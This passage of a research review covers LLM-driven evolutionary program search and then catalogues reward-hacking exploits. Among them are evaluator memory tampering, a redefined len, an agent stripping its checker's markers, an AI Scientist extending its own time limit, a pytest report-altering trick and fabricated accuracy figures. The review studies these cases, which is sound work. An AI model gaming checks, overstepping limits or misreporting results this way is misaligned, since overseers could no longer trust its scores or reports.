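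These results have clear limits. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, and they had to adjust its settings because it was not competitive when run with the defaults. All the models in this test were allowed only a little reasoning before writing each program. AlphaEvolve's scores came from the original white paper, probably with a much larger budget, and its 593 spheres are far more than any $20 run found. In an earlier abstract of this work, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems, twice as many as in the later paper.

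The evidence against elaborate archives is stronger than the evidence against iteration. Sequential sampling, which lets new programs build on earlier ones, did better than independent sampling in two of the three tests.

### Keeping only the best program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested selection more directly. They point out that the simple baselines of Gideoni and colleagues do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and they add only a memory of the best program so far. In each round of *hill sampling*, which uses no archive or crossover, a frozen model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program. If the best edit scores at least as well as the current program, it becomes the new starting point.

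The experiments compared hill sampling with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program. Both methods made the same number of calls to the same model, so differences in their results come from selection. Over three runs per method, hill sampling did better on circle packing. It also produced the best result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The two methods did not differ significantly on a problem about sums and differences of sets.

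Hill sampling's best circle packing had a sum of radii of 2.6359831, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.6358628. It took 14 rounds of 512 edits with a 20-billion-parameter model. On sums and differences of sets, the method stayed about 4% below AlphaEvolve. Beck and colleagues tried various ways to add variety or combine programs, and found none necessary on these problems.

They partly disagree with Gideoni and colleagues about expert knowledge. When they removed the starting program and the advice from the circle-packing prompt, hill sampling reached the same best score. On the Erdős problem, removing the starting program worsened the results.

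In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) used a similar loop for larger packings, keeping a single best solver and asking Claude Fable 5.1 for a complete replacement in each round. In September 2026, the final packings beat the records for ten numbers of circles between 101 and 114 by 2.4% to 5.4%. The model fees were $27.72.

The loop accounted for only part of Sander's improvement over the old records. His tables show that the starting solver beat all ten records before the model proposed anything. Judging by the totals he reports, the starting solver accounted for roughly three quarters of the final margin. The old records were also weak. Adding a tiny circle to a packing can only increase the total radius, yet the record for 102 circles was lower than the record for 101. The model then improved the solver, mostly in the first five rounds, which cost about $5.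 Nine more rounds cost about $23 and added almost nothing.

### Comparison by tokens

Researchers usually compare evolutionary systems by giving each the same number of proposals. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours evolution over independent sampling, because evolutionary prompts use more tokens. They contain the parent program and part of the archive, which both grow during the search, whereas an independent sample needs only a description of the task.

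They measured the difference in 600 logged runs, with three evolutionary systems on five tasks. One proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, while one independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. Independent sampling could therefore make about six attempts with the tokens needed for one proposal.

With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task and fell slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. Matching tokens instead of proposals made less difference than the paper's title suggests, lowering evolution's average lead from 9% to 7%. Checking the programs made a much larger difference. One system seemed to beat sampling by a factor of five on a scheduling task, but its lead shrank to 2% once the researchers excluded programs that left most of the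 work undone.

The comparison also stops about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs, because the researchers had no more independent samples to compare with the rest. At that point sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so evolution's measured leads are probably too small.

Oved and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the system. On the Heilbronn problem, a good arrangement can be improved repeatedly by small changes. On the other four tasks, starting afresh works almost as well as editing an earlier attempt. Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Heilbronn problem, where independent sampling was the worst method and sequential sampling equalled AlphaEvolve.

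*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by the same team, examines whether to use a fixed budget of proposals on many short runs or a few long ones. The best choice varied with the system, the task and the budget. On one task, the system that did worst with a single run did best when the researchers took the best of forty runs. Many searches would do better with fewer iterations and more restarts. A ranking based on one run per system, like the one of ShinkaEvolve above, could therefore change with a different budget.

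### Training the proposer during the search

In all these experiments the model's weights stay fixed. Other systems train the model on the problem while they search, so selection changes the model as well as the archive. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best known of these systems, TTT-Discover.

In each step, TTT-Discover picks starting programs from an archive, and the model writes 512 new attempts in groups of 64. The evaluator scores them, and a reinforcement learning update makes the better attempts more likely. After 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, the system returns the best program. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

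Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score. A search needs only one excellent program, and a model that has learned to write safe, fairly good programs may never produce it. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weight that rises steeply with its reward:

```
weight of attempt i = exp(β × reward_i) / (average of exp(β × reward) over the group)
```

Suppose three attempts have a reward of 1 and a fourth has a reward of 2. At β = 1, the best attempt gets 48% of the total weight, and at β = 3 it gets 87%. The formula has the same form as FunSearch's rule for choosing parents, but here it determines how strongly each attempt changes the model.

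TTT-Discover lowered the bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a program for Nvidia's A100 chip that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a contest. The researchers compared TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent samples from the same model, and with an open version of AlphaEvolve that had the same number of attempts. The second comparison is less reliable because the evolutionary prompts grew so long that they often left too little room for the model to finish its response.

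Beck and colleagues found that training can make a search worse. They used evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to copies of the model's weights and then moves the weights towards the copies that score well. On circle packing, this training raised the average score but lowered the best score. The best score was higher when they kept the noise but switched off the learning, and higher still when they sampled from the unaltered model. Giving more weight to the best copies, as TTT-Discover does, did not make the method work on the Erdős problem.

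This is evidence against only one way of training. On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover still has a better bound than hill sampling, which reached 0.380882. But TTT-Discover's model is about six times as large, so the gap could come from the model or the training.

Two papers from October 2026 try to get the benefits of training with less computation. *Evolving in Thought Space* trains only a small model that suggests how to change the current program, while a larger frozen model writes the code. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* stores lessons from scored attempts in a memory that a frozen model reads, which it presents as a more efficient alternative to training.

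### Open problems solved from a single prompt

Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems that month. An unreleased model produced them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them, and nobody had to write an evaluator or a starting program, or maintain an archive. This suggests that a strong enough model does not need an outer loop for many open problems.

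Even with a single prompt, a model that reasons at length can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before it answers, so some of the outer loop's trial and error may have moved inside the model. The release also didn't include a comparison with the same model in a search loop, so we don't know whether a loop would have solved any of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems.

The two approaches also suit different problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because they saw no good way to score a partial proof. A model can check a proof by reasoning, but a program's speed on a particular chip depends on details the model may lack. Measuring that speed requires running the program, and each measurement can guide the next edit.

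## Exploits these systems have found

When an evaluator runs a candidate's code to score it, that code can interfere with the test. The documented exploits differ mainly in which part of the evaluator failed: the code around the test, the conditions the test checks, a model acting as judge, or the measurement behind the score.

### Code that runs alongside the candidate

Many evaluators for evolved programs have roughly this shape:

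```
def evaluate(program, problem, correct_answer):
    answer = program(problem)
    return closeness(answer, correct_answer)
```

A candidate that runs in the same Python process as the evaluator may be able to access anything the evaluator holds in memory. Alex Novikov, who worked on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch candidates had interfered with the problem, the answer and the stored correct answer.

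Some candidates changed their inputs. Python passes a list to a function without copying it, so a packing program could shrink every item to size 1, and the evaluator would then check the packing against the shrunken items.

Others returned answers of the wrong type, such as complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimals. The square of an imaginary number is negative, so a sum of squared errors could fall below zero, the lowest value possible with ordinary numbers. Some returned vectors of identical entries, which triggered special cases in the scoring code. For example, a formula that divides by the spread of a set of numbers divides by zero when they are all equal.

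One exploit went further. The candidate located the correct answer in memory and altered it to make it easier to match.

Novikov gives no figures and does not say how the team noticed these exploits. He thinks searches over executable code are probably more prone to them than searches over more restricted kinds of object. Anyone can confirm FunSearch's record cap set by checking its 512 lists, without running the program that produced them.

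AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, but its candidates can still change how that function behaves. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied mathematicians who used the system. One of them reported that it "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Python lets a program define its own kind of list and choose what the standard `len` function returns for it. A minimal version of the trick looks like this:

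```
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible, and the evaluator counts them with `len(points)`. For this object, `len(points)` would return 1,000 even if the list held only ten points. The candidate now supplies the count, although the user's evaluator code is unchanged.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems from computer systems research and describes exploits on four of them. One task was to assign language models to GPUs, the chips they run on, as cheaply as possible without exceeding each chip's memory. OpenEvolve could rewrite the whole file, and one candidate program deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Any attempt to check the limit then caused an error, which the program caught and ignored. Another task was to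 improve how a team of AI agents works together. Some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and scored well without doing the full task.

### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. A search for faster kernels has to check both speed and correctness. If the correctness check misses errors, the search can reward a kernel that is fast because it skips some of the work.

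In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. The company reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

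Sakana acknowledged the problem in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that combining evolutionary optimization with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". Outside analysts had failed to confirm the speed-ups that Sakana measured in its own tests. Those tests could not reveal the exploit because they relied on the faulty evaluator.

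Wafer, a company that works on model-written kernels, describes a less obvious fault. A kernel requested more shared memory than the chip allows, and the software didn't reject the request. The kernel then read whatever data were at the excess addresses. Those data change between runs, so Wafer's engineers catch such kernels by running them more than once on the same input and comparing the outputs bit by bit. The fault looks like an ordinary programming error, but an evaluator that misses it will still reward the kernel.

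### Conditions that the evaluator did not check

In other cases the evaluator runs as written, but it tests less than the task requires. Many mathematical problems impose a condition at infinitely many points, such as that a function must never be negative, but evaluators often check only a finite number of them. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited this kind of approximation.

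A simple function shows how this can happen:

```
f(x) = 0.1 + sin(20πx)
```

| x | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

An evaluator that tests 0.1 + sin(20πx) at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on gets 0.1 every time and accepts the function, although the function falls to −0.9 between each pair of test points. Doubling the number of points does not help, because the function also equals 0.1 at the midpoints. A grid four times as fine would reveal the negative values, but 0.1 + sin(80πx) would still pass. For any evenly spaced grid with N steps per unit, 0.1 + sin(2πNx) passes the test and still falls to −0.9.

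A search favors functions that violate a condition between the test points if that condition makes a good score harder to reach. In the autocorrelation problem, for example, the function must be non-negative, so a candidate that dips below zero between the test points is a solution to an easier problem. Its score could look like a new mathematical record even though the function is invalid.

Two of the exploits that Cheng and colleagues describe also depended on a missing condition. One arose in a task involving language models that contain many small networks, called experts, spread over several GPUs. Programs had to quickly find an arrangement that gave each GPU about the same amount of work. The score combined the running time with a measure of balance, the average load per GPU divided by the highest load, which is 1 when the loads are equal. One candidate scored high on balance by giving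 zero weight to 97% of the experts. Ignoring most of the work made it much easier to divide evenly, but a model that ran this way would lack nearly all its experts. The researchers later required at least one copy of each expert.

In the other problem, a program had to choose routes for copying data between cloud providers at the lowest cost. The model was supposed to improve only the function that finds the routes. When it could rewrite the whole file, it produced a program that cut the cost by 90% but left some of the data unsent. None of the three systems' valid programs for this problem beat the best published method, so a saving that large was a warning sign.

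### The cache that kept everything

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of an exploit, including the line of code responsible. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). This store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself if the prompt is long. An eviction policy saves memory by deciding which tokens' results to delete.

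The researchers used OpenEvolve to search for a policy that deletes most of the cache with little loss of accuracy. The evaluator measured accuracy on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that test how well a model uses a long text. Each candidate gave every token a score and was supposed to keep the k tokens with the highest scores. In two of the four searches in one series, the model shortened the last line of this step:

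```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # original: keeps the best k tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # evolved: keeps every token
```

The function `argpartition` rearranges the list of tokens so that the best k come last, and `[-k:]` selects those k. Without `[-k:]`, the program returns the complete list. The evaluator did not count the tokens a policy kept, so a policy that deleted nothing received an excellent score.

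The researchers became suspicious because both programs scored 95.6, almost matching the model's 95.7 with its full cache, even though they were supposed to delete 88% of the cache. They inspected the tokens and found that neither program had deleted any. With the missing ending restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

The same change appeared in a longer search of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073, the search had found a real policy that scored 90.7 when it deleted 83% of the cache, within about half a point of the best policy in the project. In round 1,264, an exploit that kept every token scored 95.6 and became the new leader. As a result, the search did not retain the real policy.

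In the longer search, the altered line was outside the part of the file that the model was supposed to edit. Special comments marked the editable part, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them, and the code that applied the edits did not enforce them.

The exploit consists of deleting five characters, a mistake a human programmer could easily make. Nothing in the account shows that the model was trying to avoid the limit.

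### A model as judge

Dharna and colleagues describe how a language model misjudged candidates in ACES, a system that generates Python programming puzzles. Its developers wanted difficult, varied puzzles, and used a MAP-Elites archive in which each cell stands for a combination drawn from ten programming skills, such as dynamic programming or bit manipulation.

For each puzzle, one model receives a target combination of skills and writes the puzzle with a solution. After the system checks that the code is correct, a second model reads it and lists the skills needed to solve the puzzle. This list determines the puzzle's cell, so the developers measured variety by the second model's labels.

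One experiment started with only three puzzles in the archive. The model that wrote new puzzles began to put a detailed comment at the top of its code, listing skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal or string manipulation. The code below was often a simple script that had nothing to do with those skills. The model that labeled each puzzle with its skills copied them from the comment without checking the code. Most of the archive's cells filled up, and it appeared to hold a wide range of sophisticated puzzles. In response, the developers hid the comments from the labeling model.

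Dharna and colleagues describe the first model as lying, but it may have restated its prompt, which asked for a puzzle that used those skills, and then failed to write one. Programmers often begin their code with a comment about what it is meant to do. Either way, the false comments filled the archive only because the second model accepted them.

A comment in a program can't change the result of a test that only runs the program, but it may sway a model that reads the code. Searches for prompts can have the same weakness, and Dharna and colleagues describe one that filled its archive with ineffective prompts because its scoring model misjudged unusual text. Georgiev and colleagues also list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the flaws that AlphaEvolve exploited in their experiments.

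### An agent that removed its own markers

In most of these systems, the proposer stays the same while the candidates change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each candidate is a coding agent that can also write the next candidate. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

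The search started with one simple agent, a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the loop picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent analyses the logs from its tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

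The main experiment appears to have produced real improvements. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark that this search had not used, the best agent solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in the model, Claude. When its prompt included a very long history, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had not run any.

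To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. When the model invented a call, it tended to imitate the log, including the markers, so a checker searched the model's own text for them. An agent could earn up to 1 point on each task for avoiding invented calls. If it avoided them entirely, it could earn up to 2 by using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

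The researchers hid the checker's code from the agents and instructed them not to change the markers. During the 150-round run, Agent 96 scored 1.67 without any exploit. Its lineage had improved the detection of invented calls and tried several remedies, such as deleting the calls from the output. Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits without solving the problem. The edit that produced this score stopped the code from writing the markers that the checker looked for.

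The edit looked like routine tidying. It stored the same information about each tool call in a new layout, and a comment described the new layout as a "structured format instead of text markers". The archive records how each agent's code changed, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to this edit. A loop that compared only scores would have ranked agent 114 above agent 96.

The checker was vulnerable because it relied on markers written by the code being tested. Hiding the checker's code from the agents did not remove that dependence, though it may have made exploits less frequent. Zhang and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, but they give no counts.

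### When the test differs from the search

A score can also mislead without an exploit if the data used in the search differ from the data the system will later receive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced this problem when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They gave AlphaEvolve an existing probe design to improve and scored its candidates by a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks.

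The held-out test was deliberately different from the data used to develop the probes. Four of the nine kinds of error it measured, including missed attacks in long texts, did not appear in the training or validation data. The final measure also weighted the errors somewhat differently from the search score, because the team had used AlphaEvolve early in the project. A candidate could therefore do well in the search and still be worse at the final task.

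AlphaEvolve found a probe that beat the baseline designs, with an estimated probability above 95% that the lead was not due to chance. This is better evidence of a real improvement than a high score in the search.

### How common exploits are

Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments". They worked with 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, and others were proficient in Python. After a 45-minute introduction, they could use AlphaEvolve on any problem they chose. In three months they created more than 2,300 experiments, and several of the mathematicians published papers on the results.

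The study drew on interviews, messages in a shared discussion channel, and records of every experiment. Two researchers read the interviews and messages independently and grouped what they found into themes. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The cheating occurred even though a separate AI agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started.

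The study is good evidence that experts regularly encounter exploits on real research problems. It doesn't give the number of experiments, out of 2,300, that contained one. That number would have been hard to interpret, because many of the experiments were short trials that participants used to find loopholes and correct the setup before a longer run. The programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so participants judged the results mainly from scores, pictures and constructions, and they could have missed an exploit that produced a plausible picture.

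A rate also needs a unit, such as the share of candidates that are exploits or the share of searches that contain one. If one candidate in 10,000 were an exploit and candidates were independent, a search that produced 20,000 candidates would have about an 86% chance of containing at least one exploit. Both figures would describe the same system, but neither would show how often an exploit becomes the final result, which also depends on how the search selects that result.

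In the first series of cache experiments, all four searches used an evaluator with the same flaw. Two ended with a program that exploited it by keeping every token, and the other two ended with low-scoring programs that did not exploit it. So a flaw doesn't guarantee that a search will find it, but four searches with one evaluator are weak evidence about searches in general.

A much larger audit, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Given only the task description, leading models exploited the evaluators of 323 tasks, or 16%. The rate for evolutionary searches could be higher or lower. A search can make thousands of attempts and learn from each score, so it might find flaws that the audit missed. But a search that only tries to solve the task may never come across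 flaws that the models found.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies the problem in systems closer to these searches. It covers thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly improved GPU kernels or other algorithms, using three leading models and five agent designs. It compares the score the agent can see with results on a separate set of realistic tasks. If the visible score rises while the other results stay the same or fall, the agent hasn't made real progress. This method can detect failures that nobody would notice by reading the code. But it can't always distinguish an exploit from overfitting, because a kernel tuned too closely to a few input sizes would show the same pattern.

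Cheng and colleagues observed that exploits became much more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits. It is plausible that the extra freedom caused this, since both the deleted memory limit and the unsent data involved code that the model was not supposed to change. But they give no counts, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether it would hold for other models.

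Individual cases show how particular flaws work, but not whether one search system is more prone to exploits than another, or whether stronger models produce more of them. People can report only the exploits they notice, and they tend to report those that are surprising or easy to explain.

In the cache experiments, a more modest exploit could easily have escaped attention. The best real policy in that project scored 84.6 when it kept 12% of the cache and about 91 when it kept 17%, so a program that was supposed to keep 12% but actually kept 17% could have gained about six points. Its score would still have been well below that of the full cache, and it would have looked like a better policy.

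## How an exploit arises and spreads

An exploit can begin in three ways. A *deliberate* exploit comes from a model that has inferred what the evaluator will reward. An *accidental* one comes from a mistake that happens to score well, so the loop keeps it. An *assembled* one builds up over several edits, each of which raises the score a little. All three can produce the same program with the same score, but a clearer instruction might prevent a deliberate exploit and would not prevent a coding mistake.

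### Telling the origins apart

The text the proposer wrote with each edit and the scores of the candidates in the lineage help to identify an exploit's origin.

| Origin | Proposer's text | Lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A reason that depends on the flaw, such as "the checker never opens this file" | Usually a large jump in score after one edit |
| Accidental | Some other purpose, or none | A large jump after one edit, which may be tiny |
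| Assembled | An ordinary reason for each edit | Several smaller rises |

The lineage can reveal an assembled exploit, but deliberate and accidental exploits look much the same in it. Only the text a model writes might distinguish them, and models don't always write down what they are doing. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models on programming tasks with a flawed test program, which the models learned to exploit. Their reasoning left out the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of the exploits by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by the Llama and Gemma models. In a related experiment, one model could identify the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. A model's innocent explanation is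 therefore weak evidence that an exploit was accidental.

A frozen model allows a better test of whether the exploit was a mistake. Researchers could run the prompt that led to the exploit several hundred times, then do the same with an added sentence saying that the evaluator now checks for the flaw. If the exploit appeared equally often with and without the sentence, it was probably a mistake. If the sentence made it rarer, the flaw probably influenced the edit, although the sentence might also make the model more careful.

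Such a test requires the exact prompt, including the parent programs, and published accounts seldom provide it. Novikov's list of FunSearch exploits includes no logs. The accounts of the cache policies and the Darwin Gödel Machine are more detailed, and each traces an exploit to a single edit. These exploits are therefore unlikely to have been built up gradually, but the accounts don't show what the model intended.

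### Selection without a planner

Exploits also arise in systems that cannot plan. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits to produce a steady wave of 25,000 cycles per second. The pair left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm of such a circuit, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded circuits for producing any measurable output, for matching the target frequency and for keeping a steady rhythm.

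One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Evolution had produced a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The evaluator sampled the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal was stable for that long.

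This was probably an assembled exploit. Bird and Layzell point out that the score rewarded amplifiers even when their output was noise, so amplifiers could leave descendants before any of them picked up a useful signal.

In 2001, Wilke and colleagues worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. They wanted to block every mutation that made the programs copy faster, so they tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test.

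Dharna and colleagues describe this as playing dead and write of the programs' "understanding" of the test, but selection explains the behaviour without any understanding. The filter removed programs that copied quickly during the test and kept those that did so only outside it, so any mutation that tied copying speed to a difference between the two environments had an advantage. Behaviour that looks like deception can therefore come from a process that has no representation of the test or the tester.

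### Planning without selection

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, uses language models to propose machine learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Its developers limited each run of the code to two hours. When one experiment exceeded the limit, the model changed the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script start itself over and over until it crashed.

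No archive had favoured these edits over others. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that the attempts were "sneaky", but programmers often raise a time limit when a job stops too early, and the endless restarts achieved nothing. The model clearly edited the limit to get more time, but the edit alone doesn't show whether it treated the limit as a rule or as an ordinary setting.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models exploited flaws while working as agents on data and programming tasks. No selection loop chose among their attempts. The rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% of runs. Where their reasoning was visible, the models gave an explicit rationale for 72% of the exploits.

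In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the code that checked submissions and inferred that the checker never loaded the classifier. It then wrote plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

A model that writes an exploit "knowingly" may therefore know only that the evaluator will accept the result, or it may also know that the user would object. A stated rationale is good evidence that the model knew the evaluator would accept the result, but it often doesn't show whether the model knew the user would object. The 28% of exploits without a rationale could be accidents or deliberate exploits that the model didn't explain.

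### Rare and coordinated exploits

Even a rare exploit is likely to turn up in a long search. At a rate of one in 10,000 tries, the chance of at least one exploit in n tries is:

```
P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^n
```

This comes to about 10% for 1,000 tries, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of finding the exploit and that the tries are independent, but real tries aren't independent because they share parents. Suppose only one search in ten reaches code from which the exploit is easy to write, and the model then writes it once in 1,000 tries. The average rate is still one in 10,000, but after 10,000 tries only about 10% of searches will have found the exploit.

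Some exploits need several changes that are useless on their own. If a random edit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making each of three such changes, it has a 1 in a billion chance of making all three. A search with a million random edits would have a 0.1% chance of finding the combination.

Hu and colleagues studied a trick that exploits pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs. Pytest automatically loads a configuration file if it finds one, and a candidate can use this file to report failed tests as passed. The trick needs a file with the right name, a function with the right name, and code in that function that changes the result. None of these raises the score without the others, so random edits would practically never produce the trick. A planned edit can contain all three at once, just as a planned repair can fix several bugs.

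If a model has learned how pytest works, the three changes aren't independent, because once it attempts to alter the report, it can use what it has learned to make all of them together. The expected wait therefore depends on how often the model makes that attempt. If it does so once in 1,000 tries, the wait falls from a billion tries to 1,000.

### Spread through the archive

Once the loop has kept an exploit, its share of the archive can grow quickly. If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit and that share doubles each round, exploits fill the archive in about ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That assumes the doubling continues until no other candidates remain. If an exploit instead leaves twice as many offspring as any other candidate, growth slows as exploits begin to compete with each other:

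```
new share = 2 × share / (1 + share)
```

| Round | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exploits | 0.1% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 97.0% | 99.9% |

Both calculations assume that offspring inherit the exploit. If more than half of all edits broke it, a rare exploit with this advantage would tend to die out.

Some loops favour the best candidate much more strongly. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used islands of at most five programs and drew 70% of parents from the top fifth by score. If the draw is within an island, the top fifth is one program, so an exploit with the highest score would immediately become the parent of about 70% of that island's new candidates. Migration would then carry copies to neighbouring islands.

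The task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, scored by the sum of their radii. No radius can exceed 0.5, so no valid score can exceed 13. When the researchers switched off their check for exploits, the stronger of two models reached a recorded score above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that an inflated score can make the rest of a search "effectively meaningless". But with the check off, the stronger model also found a valid packing that scored 2.63599, equal to the best result with the check on. The valid packing may have come from a different run than the exploit, since each condition had two runs, or from earlier in the same run.

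An exploit can also spread by example, because the proposer reads programs from the archive. Hu and colleagues tested this with models they had not trained to exploit anything. They gave each model several programs that had passed the flawed tests on other tasks, all written by a model that had learned to exploit them. The table gives the percentage of new programs that contained a confirmed exploit after the model had read five examples:

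| Model reading the examples | Source that mainly altered the test report | Source that mainly ended the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The altered report spread more easily, perhaps because a configuration file looks like a normal part of a test setup, while a command that ends the program has no obvious place in a solution.

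The researchers then removed the original source. They gave each model's passing programs as examples to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this step to form a chain. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, exploits persisted in several chains and sometimes became more common.

A short calculation shows why difficulty matters. Let k be the number of examples, θ the chance that the model exploits the test after reading exactly one exploit among them, and u its chance of solving the task after reading none. While exploits are rare, a share x of them puts one among the k examples with a probability of about kx. The model then writes about kxθ new exploits for every u honest solutions, so each step multiplies the share by roughly:

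```
k × θ / u
```

With five examples and θ = 5%, the factor is 0.5 if the model solves half the tasks honestly, and the exploit dies out. If it solves only a tenth of them, the factor is 2.5 and the exploit spreads. This assumes that examples are independent draws and that the model's chances stay the same.

In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, justifications also became more frequent and more persuasive in the programs that ended the tests early. Selection may explain this too, since the next model is more likely to copy a trick that comes with a convincing comment.

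### Does common sense prevent exploits?

A model trained on human writing might avoid bizarre solutions. Dharna and colleagues argue that it might instead make exploits worse, because it can draw on more ways to satisfy an evaluator. Their own collection contains evidence for both views.

In one case, researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, first by imitating videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. A glitch let a player make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it, and the reward counted it as real. The agent that had learned from all kinds of play used the glitch, but a version trained only on the first minutes of human games, when players make basic tools properly, did not. The researchers attributed the difference to this version's stronger habit of making tools the normal way.

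The other case comes from the dungeon game NetHack. A language model's judgments of what looked like progress guided the training of an agent whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of games without ever leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which change how monsters look, and waited until a monster next to it looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this exploit. The researchers speculated that the language model's guidance had led the agent to explore more of the game's rules.

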